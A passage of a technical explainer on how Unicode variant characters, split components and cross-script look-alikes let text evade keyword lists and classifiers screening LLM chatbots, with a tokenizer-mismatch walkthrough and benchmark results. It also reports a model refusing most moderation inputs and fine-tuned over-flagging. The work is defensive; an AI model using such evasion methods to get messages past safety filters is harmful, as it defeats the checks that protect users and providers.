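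Normalisation keeps traditional 書 and simplified 书 distinct, although readers who know both systems recognise them as the same word, because the relation between traditional and simplified characters is too irregular for fixed mappings. The simplified 脏 corresponds to 臟 when it means "viscera" and to 髒 when it means "dirty". 后 is a traditional character in its own right and also the simplified form of 後, so converting text to traditional characters requires context to determine whether 后 should change.

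A few characters stand for different words in traditional and simplified text. In traditional text, 苧 is *zhù*, a kind of nettle, but in simplified text it is *níng*, or limonene, a chemical in lemon rind. Conversion changes 苧 to 苎 when going from traditional to simplified text, and to 薴 when going from simplified to traditional.

The mappings in these two fields are informal. The Unicode Consortium based them on actual usage, and they may differ from official tables. They also can't connect words that differ by more than the form of their characters. A hard disk is 硬盘 in mainland China and 硬碟 in Taiwan. Because 碟 is not the traditional form of 盘, a filter for both places needs both words on its list.

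Japan simplified its characters separately. Unicode 18.0, released in September 2026, added two fields for the old and new Japanese forms, kJapaneseOldVariant and kJapaneseNewVariant. The reform changed the form of 神 and also of 学, which was once 學. To a Japanese reader, these are the same kind of difference. NFC merges the two forms of 神 because the older one happens to be encoded as a compatibility ideograph. It leaves 學 and 学 apart because both are unified ideographs. A filter that applies NFC and lists both 神社 ("shrine") and 大学 ("university") therefore finds the older spelling of 神社 but misses 大學, the older spelling of 大学.

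### Spoofing variants

Some characters look alike but are otherwise unrelated. 土 ("earth") and 士 ("scholar") differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer, as do 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end"). Unihan records such pairs in **kSpoofingVariant**, and the Unicode Consortium judges them on shape alone. The name refers to their possible misuse, for example to lead people to the wrong web address or to get a message past an email filter.

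The radicals "moon" and "meat" are a common source of confusion because they look very similar or identical inside a character. Another is the difference between two dots and three on the left of a character, as in 凊水 and 清水 ("clear water"). A reader who looks closely may notice the difference in large type, but it is easy to miss in the small type of an address bar. A pair stays on the list even if the characters are easy to tell apart in some fonts or in running text.

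Jenkins and his colleagues recommended a separate field for spoofing variants in 2019 because they have a different use from z-variants. A search can sensibly treat z-variants as equal, since this helps it find text with the same meaning. Spoofing variants, which the group had earlier called "m-variants", help a program detect possible deception. If a search treated them as equal too, a query for the character meaning "earth" would also return text containing the character meaning "scholar".

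All z-variants and compatibility ideographs are look-alikes too, but kSpoofingVariant leaves them out because Unihan records them elsewhere. A program that needs every recorded look-alike among Han characters therefore has to combine three fields: kSpoofingVariant, kZVariant and kCompatibilityVariant. The last of these repeats the 1,002 canonical mappings. The spoofing relation works in both directions and is transitive, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, the field should also connect A with C. This sorts the characters into groups, though A and C may look less alike than A and B or B and C.

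### Gaps in the variant data

The variant fields are much less reliable than the normalisation data. In 2019, Jenkins described the contents of kZVariant as "of very low quality". A program had generated them long before, based on a misunderstanding of how an older Taiwanese character code worked, and nobody had checked them. He said it was easier to list the correct entries than the wrong ones. His group proposed deleting nearly all the entries for Unicode 13.0 and starting again from documented cases, such as the international standard's list of characters that are separate only because of the source separation rule.

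The group wanted both fields to be accurate but did not expect them to be complete, and planned to start with the most useful characters. After the new data came out, *New candidates of Unihan kSpoofingVariant and kZVariant* (Yamaguchi, 2022) listed 14 groups of identical or nearly identical characters that still had missing entries. These included two pairs of z-variants, 緒/緖 and 謠/謡, and several everyday characters, such as 二 ("two"), 天 ("sky") and 田 ("field"), each with at least one rare look-alike. A pair's absence from these fields is therefore weak evidence that the characters look different.

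The Consortium also warns programmers not to assume that a Unihan field will stay in the same file from one version to the next, so a program should search all the Unihan files for the field's name.

### Other scripts and separate components

kSpoofingVariant covers only unified ideographs, so it has nothing on symbols or letters from other scripts that resemble a Han character. Unicode encodes each script separately, even where two characters have almost the same shape, because they have different sounds, uses and places in sorted lists. NFC doesn't merge any of these pairs, and NFKC doesn't merge a letter with a Han character just because they look alike. Unicode's security data has a separate file of look-alikes, *confusables.txt*, which does cross from one script to another.

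A writer can also replace a Han character with its components, written side by side as separate characters. A person may read them as the original, especially in a familiar phrase, but Unicode treats them as unrelated characters. It has a formula for joining Korean letters, but none for joining Han components. Many components are also words and often appear next to each other in ordinary text, so a program can't tell from the code points alone whether the writer meant one character or two.

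The table lists each class, with the file that a designer would consult.

| Class | Relation | Does NFC or NFKC merge it? | Unicode data file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised variation sequence | Same character, with a particular shape requested | Neither | *StandardizedVariants.txt* |
| Ideographic variation sequence | Same character, with a registered shape requested | Neither | *IVD_Sequences.txt* |
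| Mistaken duplicate | Same meaning and shape | Neither | *Unihan_Variants.txt*, in kZVariant if recorded |
| Radical in the CJK Radicals Supplement | Symbol that resembles a character or part of one | NFKC merges two of the 115 | *EquivalentUnifiedIdeograph.txt* |
| Z-variant | Same meaning and abstract shape, different style | Neither | *Unihan_Variants.txt*, kZVariant |
| Semantic variant | Same meaning, different abstract shape | Neither | *Unihan_Variants.txt*, kSemanticVariant |
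| Simplified or traditional form | Corresponding forms in two writing systems, sometimes dependent on context | Neither | *Unihan_Variants.txt*, kSimplifiedVariant and kTraditionalVariant |
| Old or new Japanese form, both unified ideographs | Forms from before and after Japan's reform | Neither | *Unihan_Variants.txt*, kJapaneseOldVariant and kJapaneseNewVariant |
| Spoofing variant | Similar shape, whatever the meaning | Neither | *Unihan_Variants.txt*, kSpoofingVariant |
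| Look-alike letter from another script | Similar shape only | Neither | *confusables.txt* |
| Separate components | Several characters that a person may read as one | Neither | None that treats them as equivalent |

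## How do the filter and the model come to read different text?

A string filter reads a message as a sequence of code points, usually just as the user sent it. The language model instead receives tokens, which are numbered units from a fixed vocabulary. A component called the tokenizer converts the message into these tokens, often after the filter has finished. Some tokenizers also normalise the text, so the model receives the ordinary 神社 ("shrine") where the filter read a duplicate. Others pass the duplicate on, and the model may still recognise the word because both spellings appeared in its training data.

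### Word lists beside classifiers

Some services now leave most of the screening to learned classifiers. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's cloud service for detecting harmful text and images, relies on trained models and has no built-in list of terms, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. The older Azure Content Moderator had such a list. Microsoft considers the classifiers sufficient for most purposes, but customers can add their own lists of terms that matter only to them.

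A company might want its chatbot never to mention a competitor's product, for instance. A classifier trained to detect harm is unlikely to flag the product's name, so if the list misses it, probably nothing else will catch it.

Lists are also quick to change and easy to audit. A new entry on an Azure list usually takes effect within five minutes, whereas a developer might have to retrain a classifier to recognize a new word. When text matches the list, the service reports the matching entry. The classifiers return a category, such as violence, and a severity score, so a moderator can't see which words were responsible. A customer can have the service stop as soon as the list matches, without waiting for the classifiers.

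The companies explain much less about how their lists compare characters. Microsoft doesn't mention normalisation in its instructions for adding terms. In Azure OpenAI, which hosts OpenAI's models, each entry is either an exact match or a regular expression, a pattern that can match several different strings, according to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*. Customers can apply a list to users' text, the model's output, or both. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made list of profanities, but it is in English.

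Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar product, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes its word filter as an "exact match" for up to 10,000 items of up to three words each. AWS doesn't define "exact", so a customer can't tell from the description whether U+FA19 would match an entry with U+795E. It also doesn't explain how to count words in Chinese or Japanese, which are written without spaces between words.

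These gaps may simply reflect the languages AWS had in mind. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists only English, French and Spanish for the word filter, and AWS warns that guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". The learned filters for harmful content also support Chinese, Japanese and Korean in the product's Standard tier, but in the Classic tier they support only the same three languages as the word filter. A customer who wants to block a Chinese product name on Bedrock therefore can't rely on the word filter, and the learned filters are designed to detect harmful content, not product names.

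Some products let a list ignore the difference between capital and small letters. *Content filters in Guardrails*, a product manual from the data software company Cloudera, gives the example of an entry that matches "Secret", "SECRET" and "secret". Ignoring case is a simple kind of folding, which means replacing characters with a chosen representative so that variants compare as equal. Case folding doesn't help with 神社, because Han characters have no capitals. Cloudera's product also accepts Python regular expressions, but these compare code points too and don't normalise the text.

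A customer could list every spelling separately, but the list would fill up quickly. 神社 has 25 encodings, so 400 words like it would fill an AWS list, which holds 10,000 entries. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also allows 10,000 terms, across all of a customer's lists. A regular expression can cover several spellings in one entry, but whoever writes it still has to know which spellings to include.

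### Keyword libraries in China

Chinese rules give word lists a larger role. TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), a technical document from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, covers public generative AI services in mainland China. Providers assess themselves against it when they register a service with the authorities. They must use methods such as keywords and classifiers to check what users enter. If someone enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row, or five times in a day, the provider must take action such as suspending the service. A filter that wrongly matches harmless text could therefore cause a person to lose access.

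TC260 recommends a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week. The library has to cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight of these concern breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or promoting violence, and should have at least 200 keywords each. The other nine concern discrimination and should have at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider chooses the other 7,500. A provider that falls short of the recommended numbers can still pass the overall assessment.

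A national standard with the same English title, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect in November 2025. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps the check on user input, but providers now choose how many violations lead to a suspension and must publish the rule. The recommended size of the keyword library is unchanged, but the figures are now in an appendix of reference methods.

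The new standard also requires devices that run a model locally to have a security module that reviews the generated text with a keyword library or similar technology, and regularly updates the library when the device is online. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comments in the introduction to its English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

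Neither Chinese document mentions normalisation or variant characters. They count keywords without specifying whether 神社 and its duplicate spelling are one keyword or two. The 2025 standard calls for test questions in every language a service supports, but has no similar provision for the keyword library.

Providers also use the keyword library in the safety assessment. Under the 2024 rules, a provider puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model and checks the answers with keywords, and at least 90% of the answers have to be free of the listed risks. If an answer contains a listed word in an unlisted spelling, the keyword test misses it, as the live filter would, and counts the answer as clean. The rules also require human reviewers and a classifier to test answers separately, with the same pass mark, and a human reviewer would probably notice the word.

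Keyword filtering also affects what a model learns. Under the 2025 standard, providers are to filter all their training data by methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, a companion standard on training data also calls for a keyword database of at least 10,000 entries. A document that uses a variant spelling of a listed word may get past the keyword filter and stay in the training data unless another check removes it. The model could then learn the word's meaning from the spellings that the filter misses.

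### What the tokenizer passes to the model

A tokenizer may first normalise the text. It then divides the text into pieces from its vocabulary and gives the model the ID number of each piece.

Developers choose different normalisation settings for their models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, apply NFC, while Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, apply no normalisation. SentencePiece, a tokenizer library from Google, uses a version of NFKC by default. For an open model, the setting is normally in a configuration file that anyone can read. It may change between versions of a model, so a filter designer has to check it for the exact version in use.

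If the tokenizer applies NFC, it converts U+FA19 U+FA4C to U+795E U+793E before looking up tokens, so the model receives the same token IDs for both spellings of 神社. NFKC has the same effect on these two characters, but it also merges characters that NFC keeps distinct. A model behind an NFKC tokenizer can therefore receive ordinary text while a filter that uses only NFC checks a different string.

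Without normalisation, the two spellings produce different tokens. A common word such as 神社 may be a single token, or one token for each character. A rare character such as U+FA19 often has no token of its own, but many tokenizers can encode it as its UTF-8 bytes, EF A8 99. A vocabulary with a token for each of the 256 possible byte values can represent any text. The spelling with both duplicates can take six tokens this way, or fewer if the vocabulary has tokens for some of the byte combinations.

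Tokenizers without byte tokens replace every character missing from their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, so the model's input shows only that something was there. Neither the filter nor the model then identifies the word, although a person reading the message still would.

A setting in a configuration file matters only if the software that runs the model follows it. Many programs read the file with the Hugging Face tokenizer library, which carries out the normalisation step as configured. Others have their own tokenizer code. One of these is llama.cpp, which people use to run models on their own computers, and its programmers have to reproduce each step for each family of models. If a program leaves out the NFC step, the same model receives different tokens than it would in a program that includes it.

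A provider can check whether the two characters are merged before they reach the model by running U+795E and U+FA19 through the software it actually uses and comparing the token numbers. If the numbers are the same, something in that software has merged the characters. If they differ, the model receives the distinction but may not have learned what it means.

Components other than the tokenizer may also normalise a message. The Unicode Consortium notes that the World Wide Web Consortium recommends NFC for all content. A web application might therefore normalise text when it receives a message, or a database might do so when it saves one. If this happens before the filter runs, an entry for the ordinary 神社 will also match the duplicates. If it happens afterwards, the stored copy will contain a listed word that wasn't in the text the filter checked.

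### 神社 from the user to the screen

Suppose someone copies 神社 from an old Japanese document, pastes it into a chatbot and asks what the word means. The software that converted the document to Unicode had encoded the word as U+FA19 U+FA4C. The chatbot's input and output filters both list the ordinary spelling, and neither normalises the text. The table follows the word through two versions of the service that differ only in their tokenizers. In both, the model repeats the word in its reply, using the spelling the model received.

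| Stage | Tokenizer applies NFC | Tokenizer does not normalise |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | U+FA19 U+FA4C | U+FA19 U+FA4C |
| Input filter | No match | No match |
| Text that the tokens represent | U+795E U+793E | U+FA19 U+FA4C |
| Word in the model's reply | U+795E U+793E | U+FA19 U+FA4C |
| Output filter | Match | No match |
| User's screen | A notice that the service has blocked the reply | 神社, with the older shapes if the font has them |

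In the first version, the service accepts the question but blocks the answer, and the user, who has done nothing unusual, gets no useful explanation. A moderator who investigates may also be confused if the service keeps only a log reconstructed from the model's tokens. That log contains the ordinary 神社, so the input filter appears to have missed a word on its own list. A log of the original message would contain U+FA19 U+FA4C, which explains the missed match.

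In the second version, the word passes both filters only if the model copies the user's spelling. It may well not, because the ordinary 神社 is far more common in modern text, and a model that understands the question could easily use that form in its answer. The output filter would then match, as in the first version. The same question might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because many chatbots choose their words partly at random.

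A tokenizer that normalises text does so only on the way into the model. The software that turns the model's output tokens back into text normally doesn't normalise the result. If the vocabulary includes byte tokens, even a model with an NFC tokenizer could in principle write U+FA19 by producing its three bytes in sequence. This is unlikely to happen by accident if the developer used the same tokenizer in training, because that character would never have appeared in the text the model was trained on.

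Many services also send the reply to the screen in small pieces while the model is still writing. If a character consists of three byte tokens, the software has to wait for all three before displaying it. A filter that checks each piece separately might get 神 in one and 社 in the next, and miss the word 神社 even in its ordinary spelling. The Unicode Consortium points out that any part of a normalised text is itself normalised. A listed word may still be split between two pieces, though, so normalising the text doesn't solve this.

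The result is different if the user's message contains variation sequences, U+795E U+FE00 U+793E U+FE00. NFC doesn't remove the invisible selectors, so in both versions of the service the input filter finds no match and the model receives all four code points. The model might ignore the selectors and read only the ordinary characters. If it answers with a plain 神社, the output filter will catch the word that the input filter missed.

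Normalisation does not convert either 大学 or 大學 (both "university") to the other, so the tokenizer setting makes no difference here. Both spellings use common characters, which are likely to have their own tokens in a vocabulary designed for Chinese and Japanese, so a capable model will almost certainly understand both.

### Checking a text before converting it

Security engineers have long known this kind of fault. *CWE-180*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes programs that check an input before canonicalising it (converting it to a standard form). The check misses anything that becomes forbidden only when converted.

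MITRE's example is a program that should open files only in the folder /safe_dir/. The program checks that the requested path begins with /safe_dir/ and then converts the path to its standard form. The path /safe_dir/../ passes the check, but two dots mean "go up one folder", so its standard form is /, the top folder of the disk. The program should instead convert the path first and then check the result.

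The catalogue links this weakness to a rule for Java programmers, "Normalize strings before validating them". *CWE-180*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives the same advice and relates it to character encodings and the need to support many languages.

A service that filters a message before its tokenizer applies NFC has the same fault as the file program. The string U+FA19 U+FA4C passes the filter, and NFC then converts it to a word on the filter's list. This version of the fault is the easiest to understand because Unicode defines the conversion exactly. If the filter's designer finds out which normalization form the tokenizer uses, they can work out in advance what text the model will receive.

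MITRE also warns programmers not to decode the same input twice, since the second pass may produce text that hasn't been checked. Repeating a normalisation is harmless, but repeating other conversions can change the result. Web addresses, for instance, can represent a character as a percent sign and a number, and decoding an address twice can give a different result from decoding it once. A service that performs several conversions therefore has to consider all of them.

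The problem is harder when the model has learned that two spellings mean the same thing. Language models learn from the contexts in which words appear. In their training text, 大学 and 大學 both occur near words for students, professors and entrance exams, so the model comes to treat them in much the same way without ever rewriting one as the other.

MITRE advises converting an input to the application's "current internal representation" before checking it. For a file path, that representation is another string, which the program can compare with the permitted folder. A language model, however, represents a word as a large set of numbers that depend on the surrounding text, and these don't include a standard spelling that a filter could look up. So the filter's designer can only guess which spellings the model treats as equal and build a table of them.

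That guess will be more reliable for some spellings than for others. If a model was trained on a lot of Chinese, 學 and 学 must have appeared many times in its training data. U+FA19 may have appeared only rarely, and as a string of bytes rather than a single token. One model may therefore recognise a duplicate that another does not, so a filter table that suits one may not suit the other. Tests of Chinese moderation show how much such changes in spelling matter.

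The mismatch can also begin with the model's reply, even if the user typed nothing unusual. Suppose a provider's list contains 书店 ("bookshop") in simplified characters only. A user in Taiwan asks a question in traditional characters, and the model's answer, also in traditional characters, includes 書店. The output filter finds no match, but the user reads 書店 as the same word.

A program can also do the conversion. If a reply contains U+FA19 U+FA4C and another application normalises it before publishing, the published page will contain the ordinary 神社. A later search of the page for words on the provider's list will find one, although the output filter detected none.

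### Classifiers with their own tokenizers

Learned classifiers don't compare listed strings, but they can also have this problem. A text classifier is usually a language model too, often smaller than the one it protects, and it has its own tokenizer. The two tokenizers may process the same message differently.

The Japanese sentence 神社に行きたい ("I want to go to a shrine") can be written with the duplicate code points for 神社. If the classifier's tokenizer has no byte tokens and doesn't normalise, the classifier receives two unknown tokens followed by "I want to go to". The main model's tokenizer may apply NFC, in which case the model answers the full request even though the classifier checked it without its most important word.

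The reverse can happen if the classifier's tokenizer applies NFKC and the main model's doesn't. The classifier then receives the ordinary spelling and can classify it properly, even if the main model handles the duplicate poorly. This is safer, but the classifier and the model still receive different text. For instance, once NFKC has turned ㊙ into 秘, the classifier can't distinguish ㊙ used as a label from 秘 used as part of a word.

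Giving both models the same tokenizer would remove this difference, but the models would still have learned different things. A large model may recognize a rare variant from its broad training data, while a small classifier's training data may contain few or no examples of it, especially if its developers used mainly text in ordinary spelling.

Commercial classifiers don't seem to cover all scripts equally. AWS says it tuned and tested its Standard-tier filter for harmful content for simplified Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but only tested it for traditional Chinese. Microsoft lists eight languages in which it specifically trained and tested its Content Safety models, including Chinese and Japanese but not Korean, though it says the service can also work in other languages.

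Classifiers have an advantage over lists because they can learn to recognise altered text from examples. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), the Standard tier is better at detecting harmful content that has been modified, for instance with typographical errors. A typing error in an English word usually leaves most of its letters in place, but changing both code points in a two-character Chinese word can leave the classifier with no familiar token from the original.

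## How much do altered characters weaken Chinese moderation in tests?

Most language models moderate Chinese worse when someone alters the characters, although the strongest models tested did almost as well as on the original text. In one test of 12 models, about three-quarters of the decisions that were correct on the original text stayed correct. But researchers have mostly tested changes that normalisation can't repair, and nobody appears to have published a moderation test with compatibility ideographs or variation sequences. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about those characters, and they don't measure string filters.

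### The same text with and without altered characters

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models as moderators and altered characters in two ways. They split some characters into components, as if someone wrote 明 ("bright") as 日月. In others, they replaced components with similar-looking symbols from other scripts.

The researchers took 980 short texts from three existing collections and gave each text one of four labels. "Hostile" texts attack a social group, and "abusive" texts contain other insults or threats. "Benign" texts are harmless, even if they quote or criticise offensive language, and "context-dependent" texts are too unclear to judge. They count hostile and abusive texts as harmful, and the rest as texts a moderator should leave alone.

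They also marked the key words that decide each label. If the task were to find texts about shrines, the key word in 我想去神社 ("I want to go to the shrine") would be 神社, and the rest would be context. Each text appears in its original form and in three altered versions, with changes to the key words, the context, or both. In a subset of 157 texts, the key words and the context contain equal numbers of replaceable characters, which makes it fairer to compare the effects of altering each.

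The researchers had a model judge the original and an altered version under the same instructions and settings, then compared its two answers. Comparing ordinary texts with a different set of altered ones wouldn't have shown whether the altered texts were harder because of their characters or their content. The 176,916 pairs, across all the models, instructions and kinds of alteration, came from the same 980 texts, so the researchers calculated margins of error by text rather than by pair.

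Three figures summarise the pairs:

- increase in misses = miss rate on altered texts − miss rate on originals
- increase in false alarms = false-alarm rate on altered texts − false-alarm rate on originals
- retention = decisions correct on both versions ÷ decisions correct on the original

A miss is a harmful text that the model labels benign or context-dependent, or for which it gives no usable answer. A false alarm is a text outside the harmful group that the model labels hostile or abusive. For retention, which Wang and colleagues call conditioned accuracy, the model must choose the correct one of the four labels.

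Overall, misses rose by 6.1 percentage points, false alarms rose by 4.7, and retention was 75.7%. Altered characters therefore made the models flag more acceptable texts as well as miss more that they should have flagged.

Accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, although the models lost 24.3% of their correct decisions when characters were altered. They had labelled only about half of the originals correctly, so these losses lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The models also correctly labelled some altered texts whose originals they had got wrong, which raised accuracy by about 7 points. Some decisions would probably change even if a model judged the same text twice, so the altered characters may not account for the whole 24.3%.

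| Altered part of the text | Fall in accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Key words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Context only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering the key words weakened moderation more than altering the context did, and adjusting for the share of characters altered barely changed the difference. Altering both raised misses by 12.5 points. The overall average implies that altering only one raised them by about 3 points, so altering both had roughly four times the effect with about twice as many altered characters. A likely explanation is that a model, like a person, can often work out an altered word when the rest of the sentence is intact.

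A string filter, by contrast, ignores context, so only changes to the listed word itself would affect it.

### Readable characters, disputed labels

The test is only useful if people can still read the altered characters. Two annotators therefore tried to name the original characters from 572 altered forms, without surrounding text, and succeeded 99.13% of the time.

This is good evidence for split characters but weaker evidence for symbols from other scripts. Wang and colleagues report 99.08% for split forms, 100% for cross-script forms and 99.13% overall, which implies that only about 30 of the 572 forms were cross-script. Naming single characters is also a different task from reading a whole sentence of them at normal speed.

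The labels are a bigger weakness. Two annotators labelled every text independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.333, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then reviewed and settled the disagreements, but the models' answers often differed from the final labels. On the original texts, their answers matched the labels for 89.4% of the benign texts, 51.2% of the hostile ones, 29.6% of the abusive ones and 5.9% of the context-dependent ones.

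Some of those errors matter little in practice, because a model that mislabels an abusive text as hostile still recognises that it is harmful. The rise in misses is therefore a better guide for a moderator than the fall in accuracy. Some of the original texts had also already been disguised by their writers, for instance with words that sound alike, so they were harder to classify than ordinary Chinese even before the test altered them.

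### Warnings, images and stronger models

Warning the models helped only a little. In one version of the instructions, Wang and colleagues told the models that someone might have deliberately disguised the text and listed the kinds of disguise to look for. This raised average retention on the balanced subset by 1.0 to 1.5 points, depending on the kind of alteration and whether the model received text or an image of it.

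Some gains were larger than the average. For two models from the Intern family, the warning raised retention from 67.0% to 78.0% on texts with split characters throughout. Giving those models examples of altered characters helped less than the general warning, with retention at 72.4%.

The models handled split characters better than cross-script symbols in text, but worse in pictures. Under the ordinary instructions, average retention was 83.6% for split characters and 76.2% for cross-script symbols with text, and 78.1% and 80.7% with pictures. A symbol from another script has a different code point from the component it imitates, but in a picture only its shape matters. Split characters take up more space than the originals, and a model reading a picture still has to recombine their parts. Two of the 12 models can't read pictures, so the text and picture averages aren't strictly comparable.

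The differences between models were much larger than the effect of any warning. The table shows retention for the strongest and weakest models on the balanced subset, with ordinary instructions and text input in which both key words and context were altered.

| Model | Split characters | Cross-script symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

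Gemini kept almost all of its correct decisions when characters were split, so language models can learn to read split characters. But the small, cheap models that some services use for moderation may not do as well. GPT-5.4 mini kept 71.2% of its correct decisions with split characters and 48.0% with cross-script symbols.

### Traditional characters and the problem of over-correction

An earlier benchmark includes a test closer to the variant characters that normalisation does not merge. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless sentences. They altered the toxic words in eight ways, based on shape, sound, word order and emoji, and tested nine models. In one of the eight, they wrote the toxic word in traditional characters and left the rest of the sentence in simplified ones.

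A word list in simplified characters would miss every word whose form changed, but the models mostly handled common traditional characters well. With Chinese instructions, seven of the nine models detected more toxic sentences after the change. GPT-4o's detection rate, for example, rose from 81.3% to 93.7%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had the largest fall, from 90.9% to 84.7%. With English instructions, no model's rate fell by more than 3 points.

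The rise is odd, because the sentences meant the same as before. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change makes models more sensitive to harmful content. A traditional word in a simplified sentence is unusual, and the models may have treated it as a sign that the writer was hiding something. If so, they might also be more likely to flag harmless sentences that mix the two systems. The study didn't test this, because its harmless sentences kept their original spelling.

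Split characters were much harder for these models. GPT-4o-mini detected 85.5% of the original toxic sentences but only 59.0% of those with split characters. Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They put ten examples of altered toxic sentences, with explanations, into the instructions.
- They fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it a little further, on 10, 20 or 40 examples.
- They told the model to look for signs of disguise, restore the original wording and only then judge it.

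| GPT-4o-mini | Toxic sentences detected, with split characters | Harmless sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 59.0% | 2.7% |
| Examples in the instructions | 87.1% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 98.1% | 30.6% |
| Restore, then judge | 97.3% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning gave the highest detection rate but made the model almost useless as a moderator. The fine-tuned model wrongly flagged 30.6% of 2,696 harmless sentences, or about 825, compared with about 73 before. Training on 20 or 40 examples gave similar results. Yang and colleagues call this over-correction. The model had learned to flag far more text without learning to recognize the altered words.

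Native speakers confirmed this when they checked whether the model had understood the words it flagged. They judged that the fine-tuned model had misinterpreted 74% of the split-character cases. With examples in the instructions, the figure was still 73%, even though the model wrongly flagged far fewer harmless sentences. It fell to 48% when the model had to restore the wording first. A model can therefore achieve a good detection rate with a lot of guessing, which a test without harmless sentences wouldn't have shown.

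These results come from older models and only a few training examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets might work better. The two Chinese benchmarks also overlap, because Wang and colleagues took some of their texts from Yang's collection.

Restoring the wording has also worked for words disguised by sound. The method in *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) uses a lexicon of toxic words and a language model to compare how likely the written word and a similar-sounding toxic word are in the same sentence. It substitutes the toxic word only if that word is more likely. In one evaluation of 200 cases, this method was right 178 times and the comparison method 154 times. Restoring a compatibility ideograph is much easier because Unicode specifies the replacement regardless of context.

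### Repairing text before a classifier reads it

Two studies in languages other than Chinese have tested using a program to repair altered text before classifying it. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) collected real English tweets in which look-alike characters, mostly Cyrillic, replaced Latin letters. They applied the same substitutions to 29,846 other tweets and tried several ways of restoring the original letters.

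Standard normalisation did not bring the altered tweets closer to the originals. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match with the original, the altered tweets scored 0.64 on average. They still scored 0.64 after NFC, and 0.62 after NFKD. The score rose to 0.96 when GPT-4o-mini replaced the characters it flagged as out of place.

Cooper and colleagues then gave 700 real tweets to four hate-speech classifiers. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a classifier misses hateful tweets or flags harmless ones. The classifiers scored between 0.24 and 0.52 on the altered tweets, and between 0.56 and 0.69 after GPT-4o-mini restored them. With human corrections, the scores were only slightly higher, between 0.57 and 0.71.

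The language models had side effects that a lookup table doesn't. They sometimes replaced letters in swear words with asterisks without being instructed to, so a string filter would miss the "restored" word too. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, often refused to process the tweets, including 95.1% of them with one set of examples.

The method is also hard to transfer to East Asian text. Cooper and colleagues told the models to replace non-Latin characters. That makes sense for an English tweet, where a Cyrillic letter in the middle of a word is almost certainly out of place. But Chinese is written mainly in non-Latin characters, and ordinary Japanese mixes Han characters, hiragana, katakana and some Latin letters.

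Normalisation failed here because look-alike letters from different scripts are not equivalent in Unicode. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this for 40 language varieties, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean, in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, a study of hidden marks in text. NFKC merged 96% of the compatibility pairs they tested but left 93% of the cross-script pairs distinct. They attribute the 4% of compatibility pairs that didn't merge to their software's Unicode data, which was several versions old.

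The other study shows that the stage at which a program normalises text matters. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect AI-written English text. They compared normalising only the training data, only each new text before classification, both, and neither. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that their main design detected when they allowed it to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

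| | New texts normalised | New texts unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Training data normalised | 94.5% | 79.5% |
| Training data unchanged | 96.6% | 93.8% |

Normalising new texts helped in both rows, but normalising the training data made the results worse because it removed useful examples. The data included many copies of the same texts with look-alike letters, invisible characters or extra spaces. Normalisation turned those copies back into the originals, and the researchers' software then discarded them as duplicates, leaving only 1,223 texts from a sample of 1,892. A classifier trained on the remaining texts, none of them altered, detected only 11.05% of the texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with invisible spaces. When the researchers normalised the new texts first, both figures rose to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

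The benefit was limited to those two kinds of alteration, out of twelve categories in the test. Mady and colleagues trained each version only once, and when they trained one design three times, the results differed by up to 10.68 points. The gap between 93.8% and 96.6% may therefore be partly chance, but the drop to 1.12% is far too large to be explained that way.

Besides normalising text, Mady and colleagues' repair program first replaces look-alike characters using a table, and later removes accents and invisible characters. This is safe enough for detecting AI-written English, but removing accents would turn Japanese ガ (*ga*) into カ (*ka*). Mady and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach would work for non-Latin scripts.

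### Compatibility ideographs and string filters remain untested

Neither Chinese benchmark has a category for text altered with compatibility ideographs or variation sequences, and neither compares results with and without NFC or NFKC normalization. Wang and colleagues mention "Unicode confusables" and full-width forms in their warning to the models, but don't test them separately. Nemecek and colleagues leave variation selectors out of their totals.

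The nearest Japanese evidence concerns full-width characters, which NFKC converts to ordinary ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reports how typing errors in prompts affected Japanese models on three benchmarks. Average accuracy was 60.9% without errors, and every kind of error lowered it except conversion to full-width forms. This suggests that models can handle at least one difference that NFKC removes, but the benchmarks measured general tasks, not moderation.

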